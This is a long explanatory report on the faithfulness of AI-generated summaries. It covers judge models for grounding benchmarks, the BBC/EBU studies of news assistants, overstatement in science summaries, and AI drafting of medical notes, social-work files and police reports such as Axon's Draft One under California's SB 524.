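Cheng and colleagues tested candidate judges for FACTS Grounding on 320 responses that people had already rated. People had found 252 of them grounded, meaning fully supported, and 68 not. The accuracy, precision and recall that the team published are enough to work out how many mistakes each judge made:

| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught (of 68) | Grounded responses wrongly rejected (of 252) |
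|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (original panel) | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-4o (original panel) | 20 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original panel) | 19 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (current) | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 (current) | 46 | 69 |

The original judges missed most of the bad responses, which probably explains much of the fall in scores when Google replaced them. Accuracy alone would not have shown this problem, because a judge that approved everything would have been right 79% of the time, more often than either current judge. The team sensibly chose its judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on grounded and ungrounded responses. Both current judges scored about 65 out of 100 on this measure.

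The current judges rejected 17% and 27% of the responses that people had approved. If they made mistakes at those rates on the whole benchmark, a model that never strayed from its source would score only about 78%, so the top score of 74.2% may be much closer to perfect than it looks. The judges' error rates can't be exactly the same on the whole benchmark, though, because a model with no grounded responses would then score about 42%, and o3 scored less than that. Disqualified responses may account for some of the difference.

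Tamber and colleagues compared detectors on four collections of summaries with human labels. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faithful summaries passed and the share of unfaithful ones caught, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o had the best average, 77.4%, and OpenAI's o3-mini had the best score on FaithBench, 68.8%.

Splitting summaries into claims did not help the strongest judges. GPT-4o averaged 73.0% when it checked a list of claims and about 77% when it read the whole summary, though the instructions also differed. Splitting is still useful when a person will review the result, because it shows them which claims to look up.

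Showing the judge worked examples helped much more. In a method called FaithJudge, o3-mini received nine other summaries of the same article in which people had marked the errors, and its balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose to 84%. It still missed 74 of 396 summaries with unwanted errors and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 clean ones. A majority vote among several models did no better. Because the method needs summaries of the same article that people have marked up, it is useful for ranking models but can't check a summary of a new document.

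Judges can also rank summaries instead of passing or failing them. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), several judge models and a group of crowd workers each ranked six summaries of the same text on four aspects of quality. The models agreed with the majority of crowd workers on 71.5% to 84.2% of pairs of summaries, compared with 50% expected by chance.

### People are not a perfect yardstick

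All of these figures depend on the assumption that human verdicts are correct. Zhang and colleagues tested that assumption on four widely used benchmarks in which people had given each summary a single label, faithful or unfaithful. They then used five language models to judge every sentence separately.

The annotators seem to have passed summaries that were mostly right. If they had applied the strict rule, their labels should have followed the worst sentence in each summary. Instead, the labels matched the average sentence better for all five models on two of the benchmarks, and for three of the five models on the other two benchmarks.

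The researchers then looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful even though all five models had flagged the same sentence or sentences as unsupported. These made up between 2% and 40% of the summaries labelled faithful, depending on the benchmark. An annotator checked up to 25 of them from each benchmark against the source and found that 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were unsupported. The researchers picked the most suspicious cases, so this is not a general rate of disagreement between people, but it shows that people can label a summary faithful when it contains a plain error.

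If a detector flags a real error that the annotators did not mark, the benchmark counts it as a false alarm, so a developer who tunes the detector to match the annotators will make it more lenient. Asking annotators to judge each sentence should help, although Zhang and colleagues found unsupported claims in some sentences that people had approved individually.

Tamber and colleagues note that FaithBench's annotators often disagreed about which errors were benign or questionable. FaithJudge also had trouble with benign errors, passing 50 of the 84 summaries labelled benign. A benchmark for evidence could avoid most of these disagreements by counting every addition as an error, even a well-known fact.

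### Where judges fail

Step 2, finding the right passage, is harder when the source is long. Vectara found that models made more errors on longer articles, and a judge searching the same text may find a sentence on page 4 that supports a claim but miss the correction on page 19. Claim-by-claim checking can also miss splices. The BBC's *Panorama* clip would have passed because Trump did say both halves of it, and checking each half separately would not reveal the fifty minutes between them. A checker has to test how claims fit together as well as whether each one appears in the source.

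Overstatement is easy to miss because nearly all the words are right. If "The heater may have started the fire" becomes "The heater started the fire", a judge that finds a passage about the heater and the fire may approve it. Zhang and colleagues found overstatement among the recurring errors in summaries labelled "faithful". Splitting a summary into claims can also create overstatement. Given "The investigator suspects that the heater was faulty and started the fire," a careless splitter will produce the claim "The heater started the fire", which removes the doubt before checking begins. Each claim should keep the qualifications of the sentence it came from.

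A judge may also favour the model it grades, especially if the two are the same. Google uses two judges from different companies because earlier research found that models rate their own output too highly. Even so, the two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, came second and third in the FACTS Grounding table, behind another Gemini model. This doesn't prove favouritism, since models good enough to judge may also be good at the task, and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.1 did badly.

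In a small check, Tamber and colleagues found little sign that AI judges favour their own summaries. Gemini 2.0 Flash, acting as judge, rated its own summaries slightly below o3-mini's, while two judges from other companies put Gemini 2.0 Flash first.

Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* calls for researchers without ties to any AI company to repeat the evaluation. In the meantime, Google could publish each judge's scores separately. If GPT-5 ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash as highly as Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked itself, the suspicion that Gemini favours itself would mostly disappear.

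## How faithful are AI summaries in practice?

Leaderboards test models on supplied documents. In ordinary use, a chatbot often has to find its own sources, and nobody checks its answer before someone relies on it. Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026) reports a global Reuters Institute survey in which 10% of people, and 16% of those under 35, said they used AI chatbots for news. *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) gives a higher figure for Britain. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026).

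Most of the errors these readers meet are of five kinds. The examples below all come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters.

| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Invention | Perplexity quoted a Birmingham City Council spokesperson in words that journalists could not find anywhere. |
| Altered quotation | Perplexity turned a union leader's "savage pay cuts" into "drastic pay reductions", inside quotation marks. |
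| Overstatement | A Georgian broadcaster's site had nothing on whether Elon Musk gave a Nazi salute. Perplexity concluded that, according to the site, he did not. |
| Material omission | Gemini used Kremlin websites to explain how long Vladimir Putin had been president, and left out the constitutional changes that let him stay. |
| Lost attribution | Copilot presented a Czech politician's praise of NATO as fact. |

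The altered quotation might pass the *Masson* test, because a reader still learns that the union objected to large pay cuts. But it would break the Associated Press's rule, and it makes the union leader sound calmer than she was.

### Two studies of news answers

In its first study, published in February 2025, the BBC gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website and asked them questions about the news, telling them to use BBC articles where possible. BBC journalists who knew the subjects reviewed the 362 answers (Owen, 2025) and found significant problems in 51% of them. Of the answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced factual errors, and 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article (Advanced Television, *Study*, 2025).

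The second study, in October 2025, was much larger. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of the four assistants, in 14 languages. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own coverage where possible. Its journalists rated every answer on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, added opinion, and context. For each criterion they could choose no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". The assistants had produced the 2,709 answers in May and June.

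| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

The total of 45% is less alarming than it sounds, because the sourcing criterion covers missing links as well as unsupported claims. About 42% of Gemini's answers linked to no specific source. A reader can't check such an answer, but it may still be right. Better measures of faithfulness are the share of answers with significant accuracy problems (20%) and the share that lacked important context (14%). The four assistants had similar rates of accuracy problems, from 18% to 22%.

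Of the 1,053 answers that included a direct quotation, 12% had significant problems with the quotation. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least. These figures imply a combined rate of about 10% for the other two assistants.

Some of the errors involved outdated information rather than poor summarising. One Copilot answer to the BBC described a bird flu vaccine trial in Oxford as under way, based on a BBC article from 2006. The answer may have represented the article faithfully, but the article was almost 20 years old. Several assistants still named Francis as pope weeks after his death, and one Copilot answer did so while giving the date he died. The study therefore measures whether people can rely on an answer, which is a harder test than whether a model can summarise a page it is given.

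Error rates also depended heavily on the difficulty of the question, so a single rate for "AI and the news" averages over large differences. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant problems in 48% of answers on whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of answers on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Nearly half of the answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had significant problems, because the assistants mixed figures from articles published at different times.

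### Judges with an interest

The broadcasters that marked these answers compete with the AI companies that produced them. In their report, they say that AI answers may be diverting readers from publishers, and cite a fall of 25% to 30% in the *Financial Times*'s traffic from search. They also ask for more control over how AI companies use publishers' work. One participant, CBC/Radio-Canada, is suing OpenAI over copyright. Ponsford (2025) put the complaint more bluntly in a trade press article titled *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*.

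This interest could have affected the ratings, since a journalist whose employer has been misquoted may be quick to call a problem "significant". The threshold matters because also counting answers with "some issues" raises the share of faulty answers from 45% to 81%. But journalists are well placed to notice that "preparation" has become "experience", and outsiders can verify most of the examples in the report. The report also highlights the assistants' improvement since the first study, which a report written purely for lobbying would have played down.

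The lack of a human baseline is a bigger weakness. The study did not include answers written by journalists and marked by the same rules, so it can't show how much worse the assistants are than a newsroom. Newsrooms do make these mistakes. *Panorama* had already broadcast its spliced Trump speech when Deborah Turness, then head of BBC News, said in response to the first study that AI companies were "playing with fire", as Press Gazette reported. The EBU's announcement of the second study, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), overstates the result. It puts the rate of misrepresentation at 45% in its headline, but that figure includes answers whose main fault was a missing link.

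The AI companies have said little about the details. OpenAI replied to the first study that it was working with publishers to make citations more accurate. When the second appeared, Reuters asked the companies for comment, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*. OpenAI and Microsoft had earlier said they were trying to solve the problem of invented content. Perplexity advertised 93.9% accuracy for its Deep Research mode, but that score came from a test of short factual questions, which does not measure whether its quotations match their sources. The companies could best reply by publishing their own error rates by language and country, as the broadcasters have asked.

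### Apple's notification summaries

In late 2024 Apple's phones began to condense groups of notifications into a line or two, without the user asking a question. In December, a summary shown under the BBC News logo falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American health insurance executive, had shot himself. The same notification summarised two other BBC stories correctly. Another summary, of *New York Times* alerts, stated that Benjamin Netanyahu had been arrested, when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant. In January 2025 a summary named Luke Littler world darts champion before he had played the final.

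These cases came to light through complaints, so they can't show how often the summaries were wrong, but they illustrate why the task is hard. By the time a news alert is published, an editor has usually removed everything that could safely go. Shortening it again means cutting words its meaning depends on, such as "warrant". The errors also appeared under the publisher's name, so a reader who spotted one would have blamed the BBC.

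Apple first promised to make clearer which notifications its software had summarised. Later in January it switched the feature off for news and entertainment apps. The feature returned for those apps with iOS 26 in September 2025, with a choice of whether to turn it on and a warning that summarising might change a headline's meaning. The choice is an improvement, since nobody now gets rewritten headlines without agreeing to them. The warning probably achieves less, because it can't identify which headlines have changed in meaning.

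### Science summaries that claim too much

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) studied only overstatement. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, the newest tested in March 2025. The models summarised 100 abstracts from medical journals, 100 from general science journals such as *Nature*, and 100 full clinical articles. Two experts coded whether each text drew a broad conclusion, and a third, who did not know where the texts came from, checked 100 of them and largely agreed.

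A conclusion counted as broad if it described a whole category of people instead of the study's participants, put a past result into the present tense, or turned a finding into advice. In an example of the change in tense, coffee that "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats became coffee that "does not significantly increase" them. In an example of advice, results "supporting the use of" the Mediterranean diet became a statement that doctors should consider it.

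The table shows how many of the 100 medical abstracts, and of the summaries made from them, contained a broad conclusion.

| Text | Plain request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made most models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, though they haven't tested the idea. Reducing the randomness of the output helped. At a temperature of 0, the least random setting, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Most people using a chatbot's website can't change that setting.

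One study recommends Claude for summarising science because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, which is a generous reading of the results. With a plain request, the share of broad conclusions was 19% for Claude 2, 31% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 40% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, twice the share in the abstracts. The difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries and the abstracts narrowly missed statistical significance, but that is a poor reason to treat it as zero.

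The results also depend heavily on the medical papers. Of the 100 general science abstracts, 88 already contained a broad conclusion, so summaries had little room to exaggerate. Medical journals prefer the past tense and a careful description of the patients, and the models removed this caution.

Some of these changes surely don't matter to readers. One of the listed examples changes "was associated" to "is associated" in a sentence linking bariatric surgery to fewer cancers, and few patients would act differently because of a verb's tense. Other changes matter a lot. An abstract reported that two doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option", which drops the time limit and adds a claim about safety. Both kinds of change are counted equally,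 so the total measures how often the wording broadened and is an upper limit on how often the meaning materially changed.

Small changes in a summary may mislead lay readers more often than scientists would expect. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that lay readers take unquantified claims, such as "statins reduce heart attacks", to apply more widely than most scientists do. Language models interpret such claims even more broadly, so a chatbot may not detect that it has changed a claim's meaning.

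### The one human baseline

Of these studies, only Peters and Chin-Yee's directly compares AI summaries with human ones. The human summaries came from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, and covered the same 100 clinical articles. They were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions, but the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were, with odds 4.85 times those of the human summaries. The odds were about twice the human figure for GPT-4 Turbo when used through its programming interface, and about 29 times for DeepSeek.

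Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 4.85 times the odds doesn't mean 4.85 times as often. If 20% of the human summaries had broad conclusions, about 55% of the AI summaries would, which is less than three times the share. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the AI summaries as "nearly five times more likely" to generalise broadly, which most readers will take to mean nearly five times as often.

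The human writers were also unusually good. They were specialists writing for other specialists, with no reason to make a result sound exciting. Earlier research has found frequent exaggeration in press releases and science news, so a comparison with university press offices might have favoured the models. The study clearly supports choosing an expert digest over a chatbot, but most people who ask a chatbot about a clinical trial would otherwise have read a news story or nothing.

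### Summaries that change the mood

A summary can get every fact right and still leave a different impression if its tone is warmer or colder than the source's. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) found that the summary's sentiment differed from the source's in 26.42% of cases, averaged over the models tested. About 10% of the summaries leaned too heavily on the beginning of the source.

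*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, explains the method. The researchers had a language model label 1,000 news interviews, 1,000 Amazon reviews and their summaries as positive, negative or neutral, then counted how often a summary's label differed from its source's. Nearly all the changes were to or from neutral. For the news interviews, no more than 0.8% of any model's summaries switched between positive and negative. For the product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral.

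A change of label from neutral to negative may only mean that the text was near the boundary between the two. The paper's main example is a review of a tablet computer that starts with praise, lists faults and ends with the customer returning it. The summary mentions all three. The labelling model labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, so the pair counted as an error, although a fair reader would learn from either text that the customer was disappointed. The models were also small or old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the rate for current ones could be quite different.

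The same team tested whether such changes affect decisions. They picked products for which the AI summary had drastically changed the tone of a review, and 70 people read either the originals or the summaries. People said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading the summary and 52% after reading the original review, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*. Because the researchers chose extreme cases, the average summary would have a much smaller effect.

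Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, ran a larger and better controlled experiment. They asked 278 Americans to imagine buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants first saw the product description, then either an AI summary or customer reviews, then the other. After each stage they rated the product and how likely they were to buy it. The researchers rewrote Amazon's real summaries to reverse their tone, so that they could pair a positive summary with negative reviews.

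People's ratings followed the summaries, and negative summaries moved them more than positive ones. Reading order had the largest effect, as people anchored on whatever they read first. Reviews could change an opinion formed from a summary, but not the reverse. When the two conflicted, people sided more with the reviews, contrary to the researchers' prediction. They also rated the reviews as more helpful and often underestimated the summary's influence on them.

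That last finding is the most worrying for anyone who puts a summary above a document and trusts the reader to allow for it. Judging a police file is very different from shopping for garbage bags, so the effect may differ in size. Still, an editor or investigator who has to judge the source can take the simple precaution of reading it before the summary.

Real shopping sites provide some evidence of natural bias. *Soft Deception by Design* reports that AI summaries of hotel reviews were too positive mostly for hotels with low ratings or few reviews. Part of that pattern is unavoidable, since a summary can hardly make a five-star hotel sound better than its reviews do. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's summaries give too much weight to fake reviews. The software looks for themes that many reviews share, and fake reviews tend to resemble one another. Such a summary would pass a claim-by-claim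 check, because many reviews do support each sentence.

### Which errors have fallen?

The only like-for-like comparison over time comes from the two news studies. It uses only the BBC's ratings of 362 answers from December 2024 and 237 from May and June 2025.

| Significant problems with | Error type it mostly captures | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including quotations | Invention, altered quotation | 31% | 25% |
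| Context | Material omission | 22% | 13% |
| Separating opinion from fact | Lost attribution | 12% | 3% |
| Anything | All types | 51% | 37% |

Lost attribution fell the most. The number of answers with no direct source also dropped, from 25 to one, although Gemini still often left out links for the other broadcasters. Omissions fell too, mostly because Gemini's rate fell from 36% to 5%, while Copilot's and Perplexity's hardly changed.

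The evidence on invention is weaker, because with samples this small a fall from 31% to 25% could be chance. Gemini accounts for much of the fall. ChatGPT did not improve at all, which is unsurprising because both studies tested it with the same model, GPT-4o. The comparison may understate the progress, since the first study used paid or business versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones.

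The two studies' figures for altered quotations can't be compared, because the first counted faulty quotations and the second counted answers containing them, and an answer may contain several. Overstatement had become worse by early 2025 in most of the model families that Peters and Chin-Yee tested. ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception, with a rate of 41%, compared with 65% for ChatGPT-4o.

There is less evidence for 2026. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that chatbots can get their facts right and still fail on context and judgement, which suggests that omissions are persisting while fabrications become rarer. Chatbots have also become good at rejecting false premises. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that every chatbot in a test by NPR and the ratings firm NewsGuard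 caught the falsehood when asked why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. But this tested knowledge, and a chatbot could pass and still misquote the article it cites.

The EBU said in October 2025 that it hoped to repeat its study on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still citing the October figures when it called for rules on AI and news (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). Those figures describe free assistants from mid-2025, which several generations of models have since replaced. Quoting 45% as the error rate of today's chatbots is a generalisation of the kind that Peters and Chin-Yee counted.

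## What happens when AI turns a recording into an official record?

AI tools now draft medical notes, social-work files and police reports from audio. The software transcribes a conversation, a language model turns the transcript into a document, and a professional approves it. The document becomes the official account, and often nobody keeps the recording alongside it. An error in one of these records can mislead people for longer than a chatbot's wrong answer about the news, because the record is kept and people who were not present may rely on it years later.

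### Where things get lost

Most of these tools work from sound, so they miss whatever nobody says aloud. If a patient winces when the doctor presses her knee, the draft won't mention it unless one of them does. Microphones also pick up unrelated sounds. In Heber City, Utah, a camera recorded *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, and the AI draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog, according to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026).

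Speech recognition adds errors to the transcript, including words that nobody said. When an interpreter is involved, their mistakes can also enter the record. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two commercial tools on simulated consultations containing 20 interpreter mistakes. Eleven reached one tool's note and 12 reached the other's. In one case, the interpreter left out a patient's comment about not hearing well.

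One tool repeated eight of the interpreter's ten mistakes with the patient's words and three of the ten with the doctor's words, while the other repeated ten and two. They presumably repeated fewer of the mistakes with the doctor's words because the recording also contained the doctor's own English. But a note that records the doctor accurately can hide the interpreter's mistake. If a doctor says "twice a day" and the interpreter says "once a day", the note will say "twice a day", and nobody reading it will learn that the patient was told something different.

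*For the record*, a 2026 review of the technology in dentistry and other healthcare, points out that transcription needs only fidelity to what people said, while drafting a note also requires judgement about what is relevant and what can safely be left out. An AI system can therefore write a bad note from a perfect transcript.

The professional who signs the draft is supposed to catch these errors, but what anyone can check afterwards depends on what the organisation stored. Medical tools often delete the audio soon after producing the note, partly because consultations are so private, so the clinic may have nothing to compare the note with. Police forces usually keep body-camera footage of a case, but the best-known police tool has not kept its drafts, so the police can't show which words the software wrote.

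### Medical notes

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025), clinicians compared 450 AI-written notes with their source transcripts. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

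| | Sentences examined | Errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 (44% of inventions) |
| Omitted | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 (17% of omissions) |

Inventions were more likely than omissions to be serious, but omissions were so much more common that they made up 77% of the major errors. On average, there was about one major invention for every five notes and about two major omissions for every three notes.

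These figures pool 18 experimental set-ups, some of them poor, and better instructions reduced the errors considerably. The team, which included staff of Tortus, a British company that makes an ambient scribe, reported that its best versions made fewer major errors than earlier studies had found in notes written by people.

Published rates of invented content in medical summaries run as high as 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, and Asgari's 1.47% is at the bottom of the range. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* also cites a review of 30 studies, of which only one analysed the risk to patients and only two tested a model on data from outside the institutions that developed it. So a hospital can't assume that a published rate will apply to its own patients.

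Human notes are not perfect either. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* reports that omissions are particularly common in existing intensive-care documentation. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a 2026 trial, assessors compared AI and clinician notes from the same 18 appointments. The AI notes scored higher for thoroughness (4.56 out of 5, against 3.94) but slightly lower for accuracy (4.67, against 4.83). Eighteen pairs are too few to settle the accuracy question, but the thoroughness scores suggest that AI notes may omit less than clinicians' notes do.

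A camera can help an AI scribe record details nobody says aloud, such as the strength printed on a box of tablets. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe with video on simulated medication histories, and the scribe got 46 of 2,160 entries wrong. It left out ten and recorded the other 36 incorrectly, including nine dates of birth and a prawn allergy that it entered as no known allergy. Wrongly recording no allergy is worse than leaving the box blank, because a nurse who sees a blank will probably ask.

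Under NHS England's April 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, clinicians must review the output and correct it where necessary, and hospitals and practices are expected to assess the clinical risks before they adopt a tool. The guidance also classes products that summarise as well as transcribe as likely medical devices, which the medicines regulator oversees.

American guidance relies more on individual doctors. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the state licensing bodies, advised in 2024 that doctors remain responsible for the care they give with AI. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, issued voluntary guidance in September 2025 asking hospitals to keep monitoring their AI tools after adopting them. In both countries, the main protection for any single note is still the clinician who reads it.

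### Social-work files

British councils have adopted similar tools for social workers' visits and meetings. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, an Ada Lovelace Institute study based on social workers' accounts, Parker (2026) argues that the tools could let social workers spend considerably more time with the people in their care, but that the outputs could have serious consequences if nobody reviews them properly.

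One social worker's AI summary indicated that a client had thoughts of suicide, although the client had not talked about suicide, according to Social Work Today. The social worker noticed, but if the sentence had stayed in the file, it could have prompted an emergency assessment and might have counted against the client in a later decision about looking after a child. A colleague taking over the case would have had no reason to doubt it.

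Other distortions are harder to see in a single file. Social Work Today also describes a study of summaries of long-term care records from an English council, in which summaries from some models consistently played down women's health needs compared with men's. Words such as "disabled" and "complex" appeared far more often in the summaries about men. A woman could get less care even if every sentence in her summary were true, because the budget holder would not have read how complex her needs were.

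The councils' safeguard is that a worker must sign off each document. In its response to the study, CASCAIDr (2026), a British organisation that advises on social care law, points out that some staff spend an hour checking a draft, while others under extreme time pressure skim it in minutes and paste it into the case system. The sign-off doesn't show how carefully the draft was checked. Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports the study's warning that social workers could face "professional or legal repercussions" for AI errors, and that employers were not fully mitigating the risks. It seems unfair to discipline a social worker for missing an error when the employer bought the tool to save time and then left no time for checking. The interviews show that such errors happen, but not how common they are.

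### How Draft One writes a police report

Axon, the American company formerly called Taser, sells body cameras to police forces. In 2024 it began selling Draft One, which turns the cameras' audio into reports. Draft One transcribes the recording, and a language model writes a narrative from the transcript within seconds. The officer then adds whatever the audio missed, edits the text and approves it. Hundreds of US departments use it, according to *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026). Officers testing it in Warren, Michigan, had to write as little as 10% of some narratives themselves.

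Police reports guide charges and plea negotiations. Nearly all criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, so in most cases no jury hears the officer or sees the footage. The report is often the main account of what happened.

Fradella and White describe an error that came to light in Australia in October 2026. An officer was testing Draft One on a past case, and the draft stated that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. According to the officer, the woman had said on the footage that there were "no threats or anything like that". The officer caught the error with the footage available and a reason to look for mistakes. On an ordinary night shift, the sentence might have seemed normal for such a report.

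The evidence that AI drafting saves time is weak. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, used the start and filing times of police reports in Manchester, New Hampshire, to compare officers who had Axon's Draft One with officers who did not. He found that the tool did not make reports faster. In Lafayette, Indiana, officers spent seven months trying Form One, a simpler Axon product that fills in names and addresses. One complained that a form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes. Axon said Lafayette had early access to an unfinished product.

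Some officers report large savings, including a Heber City sergeant who put his at six to eight hours a week. Savings may vary by department and kind of incident, but time stamps are better evidence than an officer's impression. According to the ACLU, the American civil liberties organisation, customers have found that Axon's tool does worse with long interviews, pursuits, traffic accidents and noisy scenes. A good record often matters most in those incidents.

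In *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, also from the ACLU, Stanley (2026) points out that companies selling report-writing software often sell other police equipment, so they have an interest in how the reports describe it. Suppose an officer says on camera that he fired his Taser twice and it had no effect. Axon, which makes the Taser, would presumably prefer a report that leaves out the lack of effect. Stanley is describing what companies could do, and a single omission would prove nothing. But a company could slightly shift the emphasis of thousands of reports, and nobody would notice without comparing many drafts with the footage.

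### The drafts nobody kept

At present it is often impossible to compare the AI's draft with the final report. Axon's Draft One, for example, did not store the original draft. An Axon product manager said this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained public records from departments that use Draft One and concluded that the product seemed deliberately designed to avoid audits. Its findings appear in Techdirt's *Axon’s Draft One Is Designed To Defy Transparency* (2025).

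Keeping AI drafts creates a real problem for prosecutors, who have to give the defence evidence that could help it. A draft that differs from the signed report might qualify. Axon can also fairly argue that officers never had to keep the rough versions they typed themselves, and that the signed report is the one they swear to.

An officer's rough draft at least came from a witness. An AI draft doesn't, so it matters whether the officer wrote a sentence himself or only left it in. Suppose the signed report has a suspect saying "I hit him", the footage is unclear, and the officer testifies that he remembers those words. If the AI draft already contained them, he may be remembering the draft, so his memory is stronger evidence if he typed them himself. A lawyer can't find out which happened without the draft. In its comment on the California law described below, EFF also said it was unclear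 whether tools like Draft One comply with existing laws on keeping public records.

Prosecutors, who normally rely on police reports, have also objected to those written with AI. In September 2024 the King County Prosecuting Attorney's Office in Seattle became the first in the country to announce publicly that it would not accept them. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025) argues that nobody outside the companies that make the tools has validated them, and that without published test results neither defence lawyers nor police can judge their limits.

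Some prosecutors have stopped short of banning AI in police reports. In September 2026, the prosecutor in Wayne County, which includes Detroit, urged caution as a small but growing number of Michigan departments adopted AI tools for police reports (Jones, 2026, *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*). In November, the Maricopa County Attorney's Office in Arizona emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use in their narratives (Grigg, 2026, *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*).

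### California's SB 524

Utah was the first state to require police to disclose AI-written reports and California the second, according to Ferguson, in *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*. California's law, Senate Bill 524, took effect on 1 January 2026. Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) sets out what an agency must do when AI writes any part of an official report:

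- Name every AI program used, and print on each page: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence."
- Have the author sign to confirm that they have reviewed the contents and verified their accuracy.
- Keep the first AI draft for as long as the official report.
- Keep an audit trail showing who used the AI and which footage it worked from.

The most valuable part of California *Penal Code section 13663* is its requirement to keep the first draft, defined as the initial document or narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence". Comparing that draft with the signed report shows everything the officer changed, and comparing both with the footage shows what the officer should have changed. Draft One, as EFF found it, would break this rule unless the department saved each draft itself.

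The disclosure on each page is less useful, because a reader learns that AI wrote anywhere from one sentence to the whole report, but not which part. If most reports in a department include the same disclosure, lawyers will soon stop noticing it.

The law also provides that an AI draft is not the officer's statement. This is reasonable because the officer hasn't adopted the draft yet, and it should prevent a lawyer from treating a machine's mistake as the officer's earlier account. The draft can still show what the officer read before signing.

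One gap is in the definition of AI, which covers systems that write narratives from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. It seems not to cover an officer who types rough notes into an ordinary chatbot and pastes the result into a report, although the chatbot can add a false detail just as easily.

Little is publicly known about how well the law has worked in its first eleven months. Early signs suggested hurried preparation. The Los Angeles sheriff's department, the largest in the country, explained the law to its staff on 15 December 2025, about two weeks before it took effect, and said it would change its own manual later. The useful test will be whether defence lawyers ask for the stored drafts and departments can produce them.

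### Does a signature catch the errors?

All three professions rely on someone reading and approving the draft, but few studies have measured how often that person finds the mistakes. Some of the best evidence comes from a related task, replying to patients' messages. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, gave 20 primary care doctors AI-drafted replies and planted errors in four of the drafts. On average the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors. Depending on the error, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent the faulty reply unedited.

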